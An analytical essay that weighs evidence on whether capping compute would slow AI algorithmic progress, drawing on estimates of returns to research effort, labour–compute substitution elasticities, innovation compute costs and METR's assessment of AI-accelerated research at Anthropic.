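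One analysis of Stockfish used the number of tests Fishtest completed per day as the research input. It estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%.

From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's tests per day grew by 23% a year and its efficiency by 55% a year. On the fitted values, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, so Stockfish's progress would have slowed even if testing had kept growing. Dividing efficiency growth by testing growth would therefore overstate the returns, giving 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

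The fitted values also give a rough estimate of the effect of a cap on testing. Suppose efficiency is improving by 55% a year when the number of tests per day stops growing. Ten years later, Stockfish would be about 11 times as efficient and still improving by 15% a year. If testing had instead continued to grow by 23% a year, Stockfish would be about 21 times as efficient and improving by 26% a year. The cap therefore removes about a fifth of the ten-year gain on a logarithmic scale.

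This finding is tentative for several reasons. The link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues say that a change in the model could overturn it. People may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the prospect of progress is partly causing the testing. Somebody also has to write each change before Fishtest can test it, so the number of tests reflects labour as well as compute.

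The estimate of r also depends on how many Elo points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used 99. Hippke found 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and with that figure the same data give an r of about 1.2.

For four other fields, they had a single figure for the rate of software progress, and combined it with broad prior assumptions.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Returns to research effort | 90% range |
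|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of experience needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The high figure for SAT solvers is probably a mistake. It is based on the assumption that hardware doubled in speed every two years and that software improved at the same rate. The earlier estimate from the same solver experiment was 1.17 times a year, which implies a doubling only every 4.4 years. Using that rate would cut the returns by about half.

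The measure of research input matters more than any of these numbers for judging the effect of a compute cap. In all four fields, the input is the number of people who published papers on the subject, which leaves out research compute. If compute per researcher was also growing, the true input grew faster than the number of authors, and these estimates of returns are too high. *GATE* still uses returns of 1.25 as its default for software, based on this work.

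### Combining labour and research compute

To predict the effect of a cap, one needs an equation with labour and research compute as separate inputs, which economists call a production function. Tadepalli uses one from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a lab doubles its labour and keeps its research compute fixed, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If it instead loses half its research compute, progress falls to 2^(−0.45), or 73%, of the former pace. Making up for that loss takes 2^(0.45/0.55), or 1.76, times as much labour. Doubling the pace with compute fixed takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

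In this form, enough labour can always make up for missing compute. The opposite assumption is that each idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test. Software progress then depends only on whichever input is scarcer. A lab that is already short of compute gains nothing from doubling its staff, and losing half its compute halves its progress.

Economists describe the range between these cases with a number called the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in Greenblatt's form and 0 for a hard bottleneck. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and labour alone can raise the pace of progress without limit. Below 1, they are complements, and the pace on fixed compute has a ceiling however much labour a lab adds. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 55% and 45% and changes only the elasticity.

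| Elasticity | Pace with 2× labour | With 10× labour | With 100× labour | With half the compute | Labour needed to offset that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.52 | 5.1 | 41 | 0.76 | 1.50× |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 1.46 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 0.73 | 1.76× |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 5.5× |
| 0 (hard bottleneck) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Impossible |

The top three rows are almost the same as one another when labour doubles or compute halves, but they differ enormously when labour increases a hundredfold. The question is hard to settle from history largely because labs have usually expanded staff and compute together, and small departures from that pattern hardly distinguish one elasticity from another.

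### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to the price of compute relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. This shift is larger when it is easier to replace one with the other.

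Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by even more. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labs use about six times as much compute per employee when compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. On that estimate, AI systems that do researchers' work could greatly speed up software progress without more chips.

They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest models as those models grow. In that case, progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run near the size of the largest models, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, although the price of a single operation has fallen. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity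 is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a hard bottleneck.

The same data support either view, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The version based on raw compute has somewhat better data. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

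Both estimates are fragile. They rest on 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and on wages that Whitfill and Wu partly pieced together from job postings and similar sources. Labs may also have bought more compute because they discovered that larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay, rather than because the price fell. The estimate of 2.58 drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of such checks as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and compute weak complements.

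The estimate near zero has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments each lab could run constant in their data, so the data can't show how a lab behaves when that number changes.

Oddly, that version also implies that if a cap on all compute stops both research compute and training compute from growing, a lab can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because the largest models stop growing too. If that number really was constant over the past decade, progress was already happening with a fixed supply of experiments, which a cap would not reduce. A limit on research compute alone would be much more damaging, since models would keep growing while the budget for testing ideas on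 them did not. I would not put much weight on this, given the assumption behind it, but it shows that a hard bottleneck on experiments need not make a total cap especially harmful.

AI systems that do research also need chips, which complicates all of these equations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for experiments as separate inputs, either of which can hold back progress. If total compute is capped, a lab has to divide it between the two. In Greenblatt's form, if AI did all the labour, the best split would be 55% for running the AI researchers and 45% for their experiments. Later theoretical work has not settled how scarce experiments would become. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems replacing human researchers but leaves limits on experimental compute to future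 research.

### How much compute did past innovations need?

A more direct approach is to estimate what individual inventions took to develop. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total compute used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware its developers used. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year.

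Barnett then asked which of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a strict compute cap. One cap limits each innovation to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Another limits developers to eight H100 chips, the hardware that contestants use in the NanoGPT speedrun. Half of the innovations could still have happened under these caps, and Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

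These caps are far stricter than a freeze on compute at today's level. DeepSeek trained V3 on 256 times as many chips as the eight-chip cap allows. The Transformer, probably the most valuable invention in language modelling, would likely have passed the GPT-2 test if only its published training runs count. The largest of those runs used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while nanochat needed 4.3 × 10^19 to beat GPT-2 even with seven years of better methods.

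But half of the innovations may not amount to half of the progress, because the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major invention, and an invention that a cap prevented might have led to others. When developers chose which small-scale ideas to adopt in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, they could test them in larger models. Under a cap, they might have missed ideas whose benefits appear only at scale. The catalogue also covers only pretraining, while much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning.

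The yearly doubling also has two possible explanations. The easy ideas may have run out, so that later ones needed larger experiments. Or researchers may have used more compute because they had it, since a lab with idle chips has little reason to design a smaller experiment. Only the first explanation implies that a fixed budget would allow fewer and fewer innovations.

### If compute grows more slowly

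*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result. It studies METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same period.

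The main result is that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. On those plans, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

This result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. The main model leaves out labour, both human and AI. They tested another part of the model using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, and found that the time horizon rises with training compute roughly as they had assumed. But that test can't show whether better algorithms come from compute or from people. Two steady trends can't show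 this either, because the number of researchers was also growing.

An appendix adds labour to the equation. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose training and research compute have each grown fourfold a year, labour has grown by 50% a year, and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown twelvefold a year. Now suppose compute stops growing while labour keeps growing at the same rate.

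| What drives algorithmic progress | Long-run algorithmic progress under the cap | Share of former growth in effective compute (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input matters | 3× a year | 44% |
| Labour and compute, with Greenblatt's exponents | 1.3× a year | 12% |
| Research compute only | None | 0% |

The simple estimate of 44% assumes that a cap does not affect algorithmic progress. Progress falls so far in the middle row because compute was growing much faster than labour and so accounted for about three quarters of the growth in research input. The implied returns to research effort are 1.3, close to *GATE*'s default.

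The last two rows describe progress in the long run, not in the first year of a cap. A lab would still have all its existing chips and could keep finding improvements, though more slowly as the remaining ones became harder to find. Labour could also grow much faster than 50% a year if AI systems did more of the research.

AI companies' compute growth may slow somewhat even without a deliberate cap. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown because they started with a modest share of the world's compute. Once they hold a large share, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

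### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence on labour and compute comes from inside Anthropic. For eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free access to its models.

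METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

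METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress in capabilities speeds up only if compute growth does. Either research compute grew faster than before, or labour matters more than they assumed.

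Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public also can't see the basis for the 80%, which is a judgement.

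Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in effective labour. Training compute wasn't growing faster, so software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2 or 3 times its former rate, allowing for uncertainty about AI's role. If labour and experimental compute are about equally important and compute stayed on trend, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

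Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code was of similar quality, researchers' total output more than doubled under every economic model considered. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had also expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

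### How much of the acceleration came from research compute?

Tadepalli objects that METR's 80% figure leaves out an important effect of AI on how labs allocate compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable. A sensible lab will then shift more compute to research. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not research compute.

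Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive. In Greenblatt's form, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1, if research compute is unchanged. But if the price of compute is constant, the company should also use four times as much research compute, and progress then speeds up by a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, so AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

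If progress doubled and these shares apply on a logarithmic scale, METR's 80% corresponds to a speed-up of 1.74 times, and AI labour alone to only 1.36 times. Even 1.36 is too high for a lab under a compute cap, because it assumes that research compute keeps growing at its old rate, and a cap would stop that growth too.

Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, without measuring what it did. Extra research compute has to come from new chips or from training and serving customers, so its price may rise as a lab uses more of it. With Greenblatt's exponents, AI labour would account for 80% of the combined effect if research compute rose by less than a third as much as effective labour on a logarithmic scale. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, says he considers such a small adjustment implausible after a whole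 year. It also quotes a researcher from METR's interviews who was no longer limited by writing code and was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

METR may have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI, since they became worthwhile only because AI could write and run them. That is reasonable for explaining what caused the acceleration, but it gives the wrong number for predicting progress under a cap, where the lab would have the AI systems but not the extra experiments. Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but only a series of such snapshots would show whether research compute grew faster after AI began to help.
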